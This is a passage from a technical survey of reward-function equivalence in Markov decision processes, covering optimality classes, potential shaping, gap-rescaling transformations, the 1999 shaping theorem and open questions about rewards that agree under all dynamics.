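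Oh and Kim treat these regions as the nodes of a graph and connect two of them if they share a wall. Their algorithm starts from any candidate reward, solves the MDP, and computes Ng and Russell's inequalities for the optimal policy. Each inequality is a possible wall, so the algorithm reverses them one at a time, keeping the others, and uses linear programming to look for a candidate reward just across that wall. If there is one, it solves the MDP again and adds the new policy to its list. It repeats this process from each new policy until it finds no more.

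In the stay-or-switch problem, if every reward within some large bound is a candidate, the graph is a ring of four policies, each differing from its neighbours in one state. If instead we know everything except the penalty for switching from state 2, which may be anything from 0 to 10, the candidates form a line segment from (3, 0) to (3, −10). The segment crosses only one wall, so the list contains two policies.

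There can be as many as |A|^|S| regions, and any method needs at least that much work to list them all. But this algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the number of regions that the candidate set meets. The running time of the earlier method that Oh and Kim compare it with is also polynomial in this number, but grows faster than linearly. A low-dimensional slice through reward space misses nearly all of the cones. In random problems with 64 states, five actions and a four-dimensional set of candidates, there were on average about 10,700 regions, compared with about 5 × 10⁴⁴ deterministic policies.

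A faster, approximate version follows random straight lines through the candidate set and solves the MDP each time a line enters a new region. Simple equations give the point where the line leaves a region, so finding the neighbours takes no linear programming. On the same problems, this version took 26 seconds on average to bring the error in the worst-case regret below 5%, compared with 243 seconds for an approximate version of the earlier method. But it used about ten times as many policies, because it has no rule for which regions to visit first.

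### The price of crossing a wall

Hidajat studies an agent whose losses change between episodes while the transition function stays the same. Earlier analyses often bounded the agent's regret by how far the losses move. This can be misleading because a reward can move any distance within its cone without changing the optimal policies, while a tiny move across a wall can make the old policy suboptimal.

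Hidajat therefore defines a *face-crossing price* as the least regret an agent can incur if it keeps to policies that were optimal before the change. Such an agent's total regret after the first episode is exactly the sum of these face-crossing prices plus a selection error. The selection error arises when several policies were optimal before the change and the agent picked one that turns out worse than the others.

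The performance difference lemma gives the loss from keeping an old policy after the reward changes, without a search through the cones. The loss is the smallest total of gaps, measured under the new reward, that any previously optimal policy accumulates. The same calculation works for the discounted stay-or-switch problem, with runs that start in either state with probability 1/2. Suppose the reward is (0, 3, 0, −1), so the agent always switches. The loss is zero if the reward for switching from state 1 rises from 3 to 3,000, or if the penalty for switching from state 2 instead rises from 1 to 1.4. Once that penalty exceeds 1.5, the gap for switching from state 2 is the penalty minus 1.5. The occupancy of that action is 1, so a penalty of 4 gives a loss of 2.5.

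The loss is zero whenever the old and new rewards share an optimal policy, even if they belong to different classes. For example, at a penalty of exactly 1.5, the reward is on the boundary and belongs to a different class, but always switching is still optimal.

Hidajat also proves that the size of a change in the losses doesn't determine how much it matters. For any horizon of H ≥ 2 steps, there are two MDPs in which a single loss changes by the same amount but the effects differ by a factor of H − 1, because the change affects only one step in one MDP and changes the path for the rest of the run in the other.

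In simulations of a one-state problem, the regret of an agent that kept to the previous optimum had a correlation of 1.00 with the total price and 0.89 with the total movement of the losses. The perfect correlation mostly confirms that the code is correct, since the theorem makes the relationship exact for such an agent. When Hidajat pooled all four algorithms, both correlations fell to about 0.46, so the price predicts regret much less well for agents that move away from the old optimum.

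Except in small examples, there are too many cones to list. But an agent can tell how close the current reward is to a wall from its gaps, because a wall is where a gap reaches zero. Hidajat measures the safety margin as the difference in return between the optimal policies and the next best deterministic policy. If every policy's return under an estimated reward is off by less than half this margin, any deterministic policy that is optimal under the estimate is also optimal under the true reward. For (0, 3, 0, −1), the two best deterministic policies have returns of 2 and 3/2, so errors below 1/4 don't lead the agent to choose a suboptimal policy.

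## Why no fixed additive or linear transformations generate the classes

Scaling, shaping and redistribution are fixed changes, meaning that they can be written down before seeing any reward. Together they connect every pair of rewards that rank all policies alike. In almost every MDP, no larger family of fixed additive or linear changes does the same for rewards with the same optimal policies. The arguments below give each step because they are derived from the definitions rather than taken from published theorems.

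### What would count as simple

A set of transformations can describe any partition of reward space, because it can contain every map that keeps each reward in its class. One such map swaps (3, 1, 0) with (3, 0, 1) and leaves every other reward unchanged. A set that includes maps like this is just the partition in another form.

The full set of class-preserving maps is still useful. Suppose an algorithm infers a reward from behaviour, but is wrong about how the demonstrator's reward leads to that behaviour. Skalse proves that, if the rule the algorithm assumes reveals at least the optimal actions, the mistake is harmless exactly when the demonstrator's real rule is equivalent to applying some class-preserving map to the reward and then following the assumed rule. To list the harmless mistakes, we therefore need to know the class-preserving maps, and a short description of them would help.

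A short description would also help anyone who wants to search a class. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) looks for the simplest reward equivalent to a learned one, to show to a person. If equivalent rewards differ only by shaping and scaling, the search is over a potential and one positive number. The paper allows a broader equivalence when the reward will only be used to find optimal policies in one task. Extending the search to all rewards with the same optimal policies would probably defeat the purpose, because the simplest may well be the one that gives 0 for optimal actions and −1 for the rest. A person could see from it which actions are optimal, but not why.

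A stricter standard allows only *fixed maps*. A fixed map applies one formula, chosen in advance, to every reward and keeps every reward in its class. A family of fixed maps *generates* the classes if applying its members in succession can turn any reward into any equivalent one. Doubling the reward and shaping it with a given potential are both fixed maps. The simplest other candidates are maps that add something to the reward and maps that are linear in it.

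The rest of this section uses expected rewards r(s,a). If rewards can also depend on the next state, redistribution is an additional transformation, and nothing else changes.

### Adding the same thing to every reward

Suppose that adding a fixed list of numbers d to a reward never changes its optimal policies. Every action is optimal under the zero reward, so every action must also be optimal under 0 + d = d. Hence d is trivial, and the trivial expected rewards are exactly the shaping terms. Shaping is therefore the only additive change that preserves the optimal policies of every reward.

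Any other shift fails badly for at least one reward, because it turns −d/2 into d/2. Reversing the sign of a reward swaps its best policies with its worst. A policy that was optimal under both −d/2 and d/2 would have the highest and the lowest value in every state at once, so all policies would have equal values and d would be trivial after all. The two rewards therefore have no optimal policy in common. In the one-state problem, adding (0, 1, 0) turns (0, −1/2, 0), under which actions 1 and 3 are optimal, into (0, 1/2, 0), under which only action 2 is. (*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) restates a similar result of Ng, Harada and Russell for shifts that must work under every transition function. Here the transition function stays fixed and only the reward varies.)

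Many more shifts are safe if they only have to work for one class. When two rewards have overlapping optimal action sets, the optimal actions of their sum are the ones in both sets. So adding d is safe for a given class whenever all of that class's optimal actions are also optimal under d. For example, someone who already knows that always switching is the only optimal policy can safely add (−5, 0, −2, 0) to the stay-or-switch reward. But for d to be safe for every class, every action must be optimal under d, and only shaping meets that condition.

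Shaping alone is not enough to generate the classes, because it leaves the gaps unchanged. The rewards (0, 3, 0, −1) and (0, 3, 0, 0) both make always switching the only optimal policy, but the gaps for staying in the two states are 5/3 and 1/3 under the first reward and 2 and 1 under the second, so shaping cannot turn one into the other.

### Linear maps

A linear map replaces each entry of the reward by a weighted sum of all the entries, with the same weights for every reward. This allows a great deal of mixing between states and actions, so it is less obvious that it fails. (Adding a constant list to the result doesn't help. The zero reward shows that the constant list would have to be a shaping term, and one can leave it out without changing any class.)

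Let L be a linear map that keeps every reward in its class, and let W be the space of shaping terms. Assume there are at least two actions.

A reward with a penalty of 1 on a single state-action pair (s,a) and 0 everywhere else gives the penalised action a gap of 1 and makes all other actions optimal. Every other reward in its class also has a positive gap only at (s,a), so it is a positive penalty on that pair plus a shaping term. L must therefore turn the penalty of 1 into a penalty of some size c(s,a) > 0 on the same pair, plus a shaping term.

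Every reward is a combination of these single-pair penalties, with positive or negative coefficients. Since L is linear, its effect on them determines its effect on everything:

L(r) = c·r + a shaping term,

where c·r means that each entry r(s,a) is multiplied by its own factor c(s,a). The shaping term may depend on r. All the mixing that looked possible has gone into that term, which doesn't affect the optimal policies.

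If w is in W, then L(w) must be trivial, since w is. The formula gives L(w) as c·w plus a shaping term, so c·w must itself be a shaping term. Multiplying by c must therefore map W into W.

This condition is also sufficient. Any reward r is a shaping term minus r's list of gaps. If multiplying by c maps W into W, then c·r is another shaping term minus the rescaled gaps, which are zero in the same places as the original gaps.

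The condition is very restrictive. In the one-state problem, W consists of the lists (k, k, k), and (c₁k, c₂k, c₃k) has this form only if c₁, c₂ and c₃ are equal.

In the stay-or-switch problem, the two staying rewards determine a shaping term. The shaping term with staying rewards 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 is (1, 2, 0, −1), and multiplying it by the factors gives (c₁, 2c₂, 0, −c₄). The only shaping term with staying rewards c₁ and 0 is (c₁, 2c₁, 0, −c₁), so c₂ and c₄ must equal c₁. Repeating this with (0, −1, 1, 2) shows that c₂ and c₄ must also equal c₃, so all four factors are the same.

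This is also visible in the (u, v) plane, where the four single-pair penalties are the four rays that separate the sectors. A linear map has to send each ray to itself. To keep (−1, 0) and (0, −1) on their rays, the map can only stretch the plane by one factor horizontally and another vertically. Unless the two factors are equal, this stretching tilts the ray through (2, −1).

In both problems, then, the linear maps that respect the classes only scale the reward and add shaping. These maps preserve the ranking of all policies, so they keep each reward in its ordering class and can't turn (0, 3, 0, −1) into (1, −1, −1, 8).

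### How much freedom other MDPs allow

The calculation for the stay-or-switch problem works in any MDP. For any deterministic policy π and state t, exactly one shaping term w is 1 for π's action in t and 0 for π's action in every other state, because the rewards along π determine π's values, and those determine the potential. Multiplying w by the factors must give a shaping term, which by uniqueness can only be w times the factor for π's action in t. So every state-action pair where w isn't zero has that same factor.

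We still need to find where w is nonzero. Since w is trivial, every policy earns the same return under w from a given state, and this return equals the expected discounted number of visits to t under π. For a state s other than t, w(s,a) is therefore how much this number falls if the agent takes a once in s instead of π's action. In t, w is positive for every action, because the expected discounted number of visits to t is highest when the agent starts there, and each step discounts the visits that follow.

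All actions in the same state must therefore have the same factor. Two states s and t must also have the same factor if taking a different action once in s changes how often the agent can expect to visit t.

Linear maps can't generate the whole class in any MDP with three or more actions, because they can't change the ratio between two positive gaps in the same state, and equivalent rewards can have any ratio there. With four states and three actions, for example, linear maps and shaping together allow at most four state factors and four potentials. From a given reward, they therefore reach a set of at most eight dimensions within a class that may have twelve.

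### The exception

Suppose the agent's actions don't affect the next state. Shaping then adds the same number to the reward of every action in a state, and this number can be chosen freely for each state, so W consists of all rewards that don't depend on the action. A reward in W therefore stays in W when each state's rewards are multiplied by a separate positive factor.

Suppose an agent decides every day whether to carry an umbrella, and rain and sun are equally likely whatever it does. It gets 1 for carrying the umbrella in rain, 2 for leaving it at home in sun, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the rainy-day rewards by 10 keeps the best choice in each kind of weather the same but changes the ranking of policies, because always carrying an umbrella used to be worse than never carrying one and is now better.

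With two actions, these maps and shaping generate the classes exactly. Shaping leaves only the difference between the two actions in each state. Two rewards are optimality equivalent if these differences have the same sign in every state, and scaling each state's difference by its own positive factor can turn any set of differences into any other with the same signs. With a third action, the maps no longer generate the whole class. They scale the gaps between the best action and the two worse ones by the same factor, so the ratio of the gaps stays fixed, but equivalent rewards can have different ratios.

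There are no other exceptions, apart from the trivial case of a single action. Suppose there are two actions that lead to different next-state distributions in some state s. Swapping one for the other once changes the expected number of visits to at least one other state t. (The total number of discounted visits is always 1/(1 − γ), and the visits to all the other states determine the next-state distribution.) So s and t have the same factor, and the ratio of the gap in s to the gap in t can't change. The case of one state and two actions, where optimality and ordering equivalence coincide, also belongs to the exception, since both actions lead to the same state.

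### Formulas that aren't linear

A large group of more complicated formulas also fails, for a reason visible in the one-state problem. An *analytic* function is one that a power series describes around each point, such as a polynomial, an exponential or a sine. If an analytic function of one variable is zero for all negative numbers, it is zero for all positive numbers too.

Let F be an analytic map that keeps every reward in its class, and apply it to the reward (0, 0, t). When t is negative, actions 1 and 2 tie for best, so F must give them equal rewards. The difference between those two rewards is an analytic function of t, so if it is zero for all negative t, it is also zero for positive t, where action 3 is best and actions 1 and 2 no longer need to tie. So F can never turn (0, 0, 1) into (0, 1/2, 1), although action 3 is the only optimal action under both. Applying several such maps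 in succession doesn't help, because the result is also analytic.

The argument also applies to the stay-or-switch problem with the reward (0, t, 0, 0). If an analytic map respects the classes, the coordinate v of its result must be zero for all negative t, and therefore also for t = 3, so the map can't turn (0, 3, 0, 0) into (0, 3, 0, −1). The same argument works in every MDP with at least three actions if t is the reward for a single state-action pair. For negative t, only that pair is suboptimal, which confines the result to |S| + 1 dimensions. For positive t, at least two other actions are suboptimal, so the class has more than |S| + 1 dimensions.

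So in these problems, any family that generates the classes needs formulas with a break or a kink somewhere, and the kinks have to be in the right places. Skalse and colleagues find that applying an increasing function to every reward doesn't preserve optimal policies in general, even if the function keeps zero at zero. For example, a function that doubles negative numbers and leaves the others unchanged turns (0, 3, 0, −1) into (0, 3, 0, −2), and then it is better to stay in state 2.

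### Rescaling the gaps

There is a family that works. Choose a positive factor k(s,a) for every state-action pair and a potential Φ(s) for every state, and use the same choices for all rewards. Then treat a reward r as follows:

1. Solve the MDP under r, which gives the optimal values V* and the gaps δ.
2. Multiply each gap δ(s,a) by k(s,a).
3. Rebuild the reward from the old values and the new gaps, as V*(s) − γE[V*(S')] − k(s,a)δ(s,a).
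4. Add the shaping term with potential Φ.

Step 3 leaves the reward of every optimal action unchanged and subtracts (k − 1) times the gap from the reward of each suboptimal action, which raises that reward if k is below 1. By the construction of equivalent rewards from values and gaps, the rebuilt reward has optimal values V* and gaps kδ. Shaping then lowers the values by Φ and leaves the gaps unchanged, so the whole procedure turns the pair (δ, V*) into (kδ, V* − Φ).

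These maps form a *group*, meaning that the family contains the identity map, the inverse of each map, and the composition of any two. Applying (k, Φ) and then (k', Φ') is the same as applying (k'k, Φ + Φ'), and the inverse of (k, Φ) is (1/k, −Φ).

The *orbit* of a reward is the set of all rewards that the group can turn it into. Each orbit is exactly one optimality class. Rewards in the same orbit have the same optimal actions, because a positive factor never makes a zero gap positive or a positive gap zero. Any two rewards with the same optimal actions are also in the same orbit. Their gaps are zero in the same places, so we can turn one reward into the other by setting k to the ratio of the two gaps where they are positive and 1 elsewhere, and Φ to the difference between the two optimal value functions.

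For example, the reward (0, 3, 0, −1) has optimal values of 10/3 in state 1 and 2/3 in state 2, and gaps of 5/3 and 1/3 for staying. The reward (1, −1, −1, 8) has optimal values of 4 and 10, and gaps of 1 and 6. Transforming the first reward into the second therefore requires factors of 3/5 and 18 for staying, and a potential of −2/3 in state 1 and −28/3 in state 2.

| Action | Old reward | After rescaling the gaps | Shaping term | New reward |
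| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Switch from 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Stay in 2 | 0 | −17/3 | 14/3 | −1 |
| Switch from 2 | −1 | −1 | 9 | 8 |

The shaping part of this group, which Baroncini and colleagues study, moves a reward within a flat sheet of |S| dimensions. The factors k can move it to other, parallel sheets. (Doubling every reward isn't itself in the group, because it would need the potential −V*, which depends on the reward. But the group can turn any particular reward into its double.)

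The set of *all* optimality-preserving transformations is not a group, although Skalse states that it is. The proof assumes that equivalent rewards have equal optimal advantages, but these only have to be zero at the same state-action pairs. It also leaves out maps that have no inverse. One such map sends every reward to the member of its class that gives 0 for optimal actions and −1 for the others. This preserves all optimal policies, but it can't be inverted because it sends each class to a single reward.

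### Where the kinks are

One member of the group doubles the gap for staying in state 1 and changes nothing else. In two of the four sectors of the (u, v) plane, staying in state 1 is optimal, so its gap is zero and the map leaves the reward unchanged. In the other two sectors, the map changes the reward, for example from (3, −1) to (19/3, −8/3). No linear map does this, because a linear map that fixes every point in a sector fixes the whole plane.

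Within the feasible reward set of any one deterministic policy, however, the map is linear, because that policy's values are the optimal values there and the values of a fixed policy depend linearly on the reward. (With a potential, the map also adds a constant.) The linear pieces agree at the boundaries between these sets, since two policies that are both optimal have the same values. Baroncini and colleagues find the same pattern in the set of normal rewards. It consists of one piece for each deterministic policy, and the pieces overlap where several policies are optimal.

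So the pieces are the full-dimensional cones together with their boundaries. To know which linear formula applies to a reward, one has to know which cone the reward is in, which is the same as knowing an optimal policy.

### Is this clean enough?

I think this description is good enough for someone who wants to produce equivalent rewards. The group has |S||A| + |S| parameters and a very simple rule for combining them, and a computer can carry out the four steps in polynomial time for any reward with rational entries. But the first step is to solve the MDP, which scaling and shaping never require.

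That step is needed however the recipe is written. If every factor is 2 and the potential is zero, the map subtracts each gap from the reward. The old reward minus the new one then gives the list of gaps, which are zero exactly at the optimal actions. Any procedure that can apply this map has therefore solved the MDP. This leaves open whether some quite different family of kinked maps would take less computation to apply.

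Rescaling gaps measured against a convenient policy instead of an optimal one saves work, but it can change which policies are optimal. For the earlier reward function (0, 3, 0, −1), always staying is a convenient policy because its values are zero. Switching once from state 2 and otherwise staying gives −1, so switching from state 2 looks like a bad action with a gap of 1. Doubling that apparent gap gives (0, 3, 0, −2), which changes the optimal policies because staying is now the only optimal choice in state 2.

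Switching from state 2 is optimal under the original reward, so it has no gap to double. It looks bad only because the comparison assumes the agent will stay in state 1 after switching. In a larger problem, whether an action is optimal may depend on the agent's choices in many other states.

The shortcut had to fail for some reward. Advantages measured against a fixed policy are linear in the reward, so rescaling them is a linear map. In this problem, the only linear maps that keep every reward in its class use the same factor everywhere.

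Mustafin and colleagues normalise a reward using shaping steps that each change the values in only one state. The steps commute, and each belongs to the simple additive family. The difficult part is finding the size of the step each state needs, which differs from reward to reward.

The same problem arises when people design bonuses for exploration. An agent in a game with rare rewards may learn faster if it also gets a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, but the bonus can change which policy is optimal. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in any non-trivial environment some bonuses preserve the optimal policies without being potential-based. The paper's ideal method starts from an arbitrary bonus and corrects it only where it would make a suboptimal action optimal or an optimal one suboptimal. Suppose we add to the original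 stay-or-switch reward a bonus of 2 for staying in state 1. The gap for that action is 5/3, so the method cuts the bonus to just under 5/3 and leaves the rest unchanged.

To do this, it needs the optimal values under the original reward, which the agent is trying to learn. In their experiments, Forbes and colleagues instead use estimates from the agent's own value networks. This version did better than the uncorrected bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, while none of the earlier optimality-preserving methods they tried did. But early in training, the estimates describe a poor policy, so an action like switching from state 2 may look suboptimal and have its bonus cut.

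## Keeping the same optimal policies when the dynamics are unknown

A designer often doesn't know the transition function τ, also called the *dynamics*, or wants one reward for a robot that will work in many buildings. Two rewards are then interchangeable only if they have the same optimal action sets under every τ, with the states, actions and discount held fixed. Rewards must now be written as R(s,a,s') because the expected reward r(s,a) changes with τ.

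### Intersecting the classes

Each transition function τ divides the space of rewards into finitely many convex cones. A reward is equivalent to R under all dynamics exactly when it lies in R's cone for every τ, so the rewards equivalent to R form the intersection of R's cones. An intersection of convex cones is itself a convex cone, so two designers whose rewards have the same optimal policies under all dynamics can still average them without changing those policies.

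The same reasoning explains why observing an agent in several tasks helps to infer its reward. Each task restricts the reward to one cone, and the true reward must be in all of them. Skalse and colleagues cite two works, Amin et al. (2017) and Cao et al. (2021), in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity.

When the dynamics are unknown, there are usually infinitely many equivalence classes. In the stay-or-switch problem, with rewards of 3 for switching from state 1 and 0 for staying, all penalties between 0 and 1.5 for switching from state 2 give equivalent reward functions. Now suppose that switching from state 2 works only with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in place. The penalty c applies either way. Staying in state 2 forever is worth 0, and state 1 is then worth 3, so one attempt to switch is worth −c + 0.5 × 3p. The agent should try if c is below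 1.5p and stay if c is above it. At p = 0.7, it should try when the penalty is 1 but not when it is 1.2. For any two penalties in the range, there is some p at which the agent should try to switch under one but not the other, so no two of them are equivalent under all dynamics.

Positive scaling and potential shaping preserve the optimal policies for any transition function τ, but S'-redistribution depends on τ. A change to R(s,a,s') that averages to zero under one transition function can have a nonzero average under another. If an action leads to a single state with certainty, the average is just the change for that state, so a redistribution that works for every τ must leave R unchanged.

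Shaping also needs more care than in a fixed MDP. The earlier example, with potentials of 2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, added −1 for staying in state 1 and −2 for switching from it. Each number depends on which state the agent lands in, not on which action it takes. If someone locks the door between the states, both actions in state 1 keep the agent there, so correct shaping adds −1 to both. A designer who had attached the numbers to the actions would still add −2 for "switch", creating a preference for "stay" where there should be none.

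If the added term can depend only on the state and the action, only constants preserve the optimal policies under all dynamics. A shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) that doesn't vary with s' must have the same potential Φ in every state, so the term is constant.

### The 1999 theorem

That last claim relies on a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It concerns a fixed term F(s,a,s') that a designer adds to the reward, and it has two halves:

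- If F is a shaping term, then for *every* transition function and *every* reward R, the rewards R and R + F have the same optimal policies.
- If F is not a shaping term, then there are *some* transition function and *some* reward R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with an earlier version of the first half, from 1975, but the second half, the necessity theorem, was new. The theorem requires at least two actions, since with only one action there is only one policy.

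To prove it, we need to find dynamics in which some policies are better than others under F. There are two cases. In the first, F depends on the action, giving two actions a and a' different rewards for the same move from s to s'. We then choose dynamics in which both actions make that move with certainty, so one of them is better under F.

In the second case, F depends only on the two states, so we can write it as F(s,s'). Pick any state z. If F were a shaping term, the moves into z would determine its potential completely:

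Φ(z) = −F(z,z)/(1 − γ) and Φ(s) = γΦ(z) − F(s,z) for every other state s.

Since F is not a shaping term, this potential must give the wrong answer for some other move, from s to s' say. We choose dynamics in which one action in s leads straight to z and another leads to s' first. From s' the agent goes to z, and it stays in z forever. The direct route earns a total of −Φ(s) from F, and the detour earns F(s,s') − γΦ(s'). These totals would be equal only if F(s,s') were γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which it isn't. (If the detour brings the agent back to s, it can collect the same difference repeatedly, and the totals still differ.)

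In both cases, some policies now do better than others under F. The rest of the proof uses the same sign reversal as the earlier proof for a fixed MDP. If R = −F/2, then R + F = F/2, and no policy is optimal under both R and R + F.

For example, let F be a bonus of 1 for moving from state 1 to state 2, with γ = 0.5 as before. With z = 1, the moves into state 1 give a potential of 0 in both states, so F isn't a shaping term, because a shaping term would have to be 0 for the move from 1 to 2. Suppose the original reward in the stay-or-switch problem is −1/2 for that move and 0 for everything else. An agent in state 1 should then stay there. With the bonus, the reward for the move becomes 1/2, and the agent should go back and forth between the states to collect it as often as possible. Ng, Harada and Russell trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that aren't potential-based.

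The same bonus is harmless under other dynamics. For instance, if every action leads to the other state, the agent can't influence how often it gets the bonus. The theorem guarantees only that the bonus changes the optimal policies under *some* dynamics.

Jenner and colleagues give a local test for whether a term is a shaping term, which compares pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end. If any two moves out of a state can be followed by moves to a common state, and every run can go on forever, then a bounded reward is a shaping term exactly when the two routes in each such pair have the same discounted total. The bonus fails this test because its total is 1 for going from state 1 to state 2 and back, but 0 for staying in state 1 for two steps. Under the shaping term with potentials 2 and 0, the total is −1.5 for both routes.

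### Why two particular rewards can still agree

The theorem doesn't imply that two rewards with the same optimal policies under all dynamics must differ by shaping, because the reward R in its second half depends on F. Let R₁ and R₂ be two rewards, and let F = R₂ − R₁. If F isn't a shaping term, then adding it changes the optimal policies of some reward, but that reward need not be R₁.

Doubling a reward is the simplest example. In the one-state problem, doubling turns (3, 1, 0) into (6, 2, 0) by adding (3, 1, 0). This is not a shaping term, because shaping in that problem can only add a constant. Adding (3, 1, 0) to (−3/2, −1/2, 0) gives (3/2, 1/2, 0), which changes the best action from 3 to 1. Doubling (−3/2, −1/2, 0) instead adds (−3/2, −1/2, 0) and leaves action 3 the best. The course notes *Inverse RL* mistakenly describe scaling as a special case of the theorem. Scaling adds a different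 term to each reward, and that term is rarely potential-based.

So the theorem settles which terms one can add to any reward without changing its optimal policies, but it doesn't describe the classes of rewards that have the same optimal policies under all dynamics.

### When something is known about the dynamics

Designers usually know something about the dynamics. In a grid world, for example, an agent can't jump between distant cells, even if the designer doesn't know where the walls are. The 1999 proof assumes that any state might follow any other, so it doesn't settle whether more terms can be added to the reward without changing the optimal policies once some moves are known to be impossible.

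Jenner and colleagues show that often none do. They describe partial knowledge of the dynamics by a *transition graph*, which lists every move that might be possible and the actions that might cause it. Dynamics are compatible with the graph if they give probability zero to every move not on the list, though listed moves may have probability zero too. In one of their examples, a two-by-two grid, the graph rules out diagonal moves, moves between the two cells on the left and upward moves on the right, but the true dynamics may have further restrictions.

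The theorem requires the graph to have *distinguishing actions*: whenever the agent might move from s to either s' or s'', one action might take it to s' and a different action might take it to s''. Under this condition, shaping is still the only additive term that preserves the optimal policies of every reward under all compatible dynamics.

A short argument shows why this is enough. Suppose F has the property. As in a fixed MDP, every policy must be optimal under F, whatever the compatible dynamics are, so F can't depend on which action makes a given move. Now pick one possible next state for each state, and let V(s) be the discounted total of F along the resulting route from s. Then change the choice in a single state from s' to s''. Because of the distinguishing actions, there are compatible dynamics in which the agent can take either route, so both must have the same total. Changing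 one state at a time can produce every possible set of choices, so V(s) is the same for all of them. Hence V(s) = F(s,s') + γV(s') for every move on the list, which makes F the shaping term with potential −V.

The first version of the paper, from August 2022, wrongly treated all *conservative* rewards as shaping terms. It called a reward conservative if any two finite runs with the same start, end and length have the same total reward. Suppose an agent must go from state 0 to either state 1 or state 2, and then stays there forever. A bonus of 1 for going to state 1 meets the condition, because the condition only applies to pairs of runs that end in the same state. But the bonus makes state 1 the better choice, so it is not a shaping term.

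In December 2022, Jenner and colleagues posted a corrected version, noting that the mistake had affected several results. The corrected condition compares infinite runs from the same starting state, and it excludes the bonus because the run that ends up in state 1 earns more. The new version also shows when the finite condition is enough, for example on a finite graph with a state where the agent can stay put and from which it can reach all the others. Complete graphs, where every move is possible, meet this description, so the mistake didn't affect the setting of the 1999 theorem. The main conclusion, that shaping is the only safe additive term when there are distinguishing actions, still holds. Jenner and colleagues leave how far that requirement can be weakened to future work.

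### Rewards that rank all policies alike under all dynamics

In February 2025, Skalse listed several open questions about rewards that agree under all transition functions τ. One is what conditions are necessary and sufficient for two rewards to rank all policies the same way under every τ.

Unlike redistribution, shaping and positive scaling don't depend on τ, but they don't account for every pair of rewards that has the same optimal policies under every τ. Skalse gives a counterexample with a state s₀, an action a, and two possible next states s₁ and s₂. The first reward is 1 if action a leads from s₀ to s₁, a small amount ε if it leads to s₂, and 0 for everything else. The second reward is the same except that the 1 and the ε are swapped.

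To see that this works, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a leads from s₀ to s₁ and s₂. The only expected reward that can differ from zero is the one for taking a in s₀, which is

p₁ + εp₂ under the first reward and εp₁ + p₂ under the second.

If ε is positive, these numbers are either both positive or both zero. The expected rewards therefore differ only by a positive factor, and the two rewards give the same ranking of policies. With ε = 1/4, the second expected reward is 1/4 of the first if a always leads to s₁, and four times the first if a always leads to s₂. If a leads to each state with probability 1/2, both expected rewards are 5/8.

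This is consistent with the theorem for a fixed MDP, in which the two rewards differ by scaling and redistribution. Here, both the scale factor and the redistribution change with τ, and no single factor works for all dynamics. Shaping can't turn one reward into the other either, because both are 0 for all the other actions and any potential other than zero would change some of those zeros. Scaling alone would need a factor c with c = ε and cε = 1, which is impossible for a positive ε other than 1.

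The example requires ε to be strictly positive. If ε were 0 and a always led to s₁, the first reward function would make a the better choice in s₀, while the second would be zero everywhere. More generally, any two lists of non-negative rewards for taking a in s₀ give the same ranking under all dynamics if they are positive for the same landing states. Such a class can have as many as |S| free parameters, one for each landing state, whereas scaling alone would give one.

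### The same optimal policies under all dynamics

Skalse also asks when two rewards have the same optimal policies under every τ. Shaping and scaling are again not the full answer. As a second example of this, Skalse claims that two rewards have the same optimal policies under all dynamics if neither is ever positive and both are zero for exactly the same transitions.

This is false as stated. With one state and two actions, the rewards (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) are never positive and have no zeros, so they meet the condition. But action 1 is optimal under the first and action 2 under the second.

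The example works if every state also has an action whose reward is 0 whichever state it leads to. V* is then 0 in every state under both rewards, as it was under the earlier reward of 0 for chosen actions and −1 for all others. An action is therefore optimal exactly when its expected reward is 0. This happens when every next state it can reach with positive probability gives a reward of 0, which is true for both rewards or for neither. The sizes of the negative rewards don't matter, so equivalent rewards of this kind can differ in many ways that shaping and scaling can't produce.

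Skalse suspects that there may be no succinct condition for this relation. Skalse also places the problem of deciding whether two given rewards satisfy it in *co-NP*, the class of problems for which every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof would be a transition function under which the two rewards have different optimal policies. Checking it means solving both MDPs, which takes polynomial time.

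This argument is incomplete because it does not show that the transition function also has a short description. In the example with penalties of 1 and 1.2, a single probability of 0.7 is enough. For penalties that are closer together, p needs more digits, but only about as many as the penalties have. But in a larger problem, the reward functions might conceivably have different optimal policies only for probabilities with exponentially many digits, and one would have to rule that out.

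Skalse leaves open whether the problem is in P (an algorithm can always decide it in polynomial time) or co-NP-hard (it is at least as hard as every problem in co-NP). An algorithm can't try every transition function because there are infinitely many, and trying only those in which each action has one possible result isn't enough. The penalties of 1 and 1.2 give the same optimal policies under all of these, and different ones only when chance is involved.

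### A conjecture and two counterexamples

In a fixed MDP, having the same optimal policies is a much weaker condition than ranking all policies alike. Skalse conjectures that the two conditions are equivalent when each must hold for all dynamics τ, except where the optimal policies don't depend on τ.

The idea is plausible because, as the dynamics vary, an action that was worse than another may become better, and the point at which this happens shows how much worse it was. Varying the probability p distinguished a penalty of 1 from a penalty of 1.2 in this way.

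But some actions are so bad that no dynamics can make them optimal. A reader of Skalse's list later pointed out that two reward functions can agree on every action that is ever optimal and still rank two of the others differently. For example, take two states, γ = 0.5 and four actions with the following rewards, which don't depend on the next state.

| Action | First reward, state 1 | First reward, state 2 | Second reward, state 1 | Second reward, state 2 |
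| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | −100 | −100 | −200 | −200 |
| d | −200 | −200 | −100 | −100 |

No reward exceeds 1, so no state is worth more than 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and taking c or d is worth at most −100 + 0.5 × 2 = −99. An agent that always takes a never gets a negative reward, so every state is worth at least 0, and c and d are never optimal. The optimal values therefore depend only on the rewards for a and b, where the two reward functions agree. So the two reward functions have the same optimal policies under every τ.

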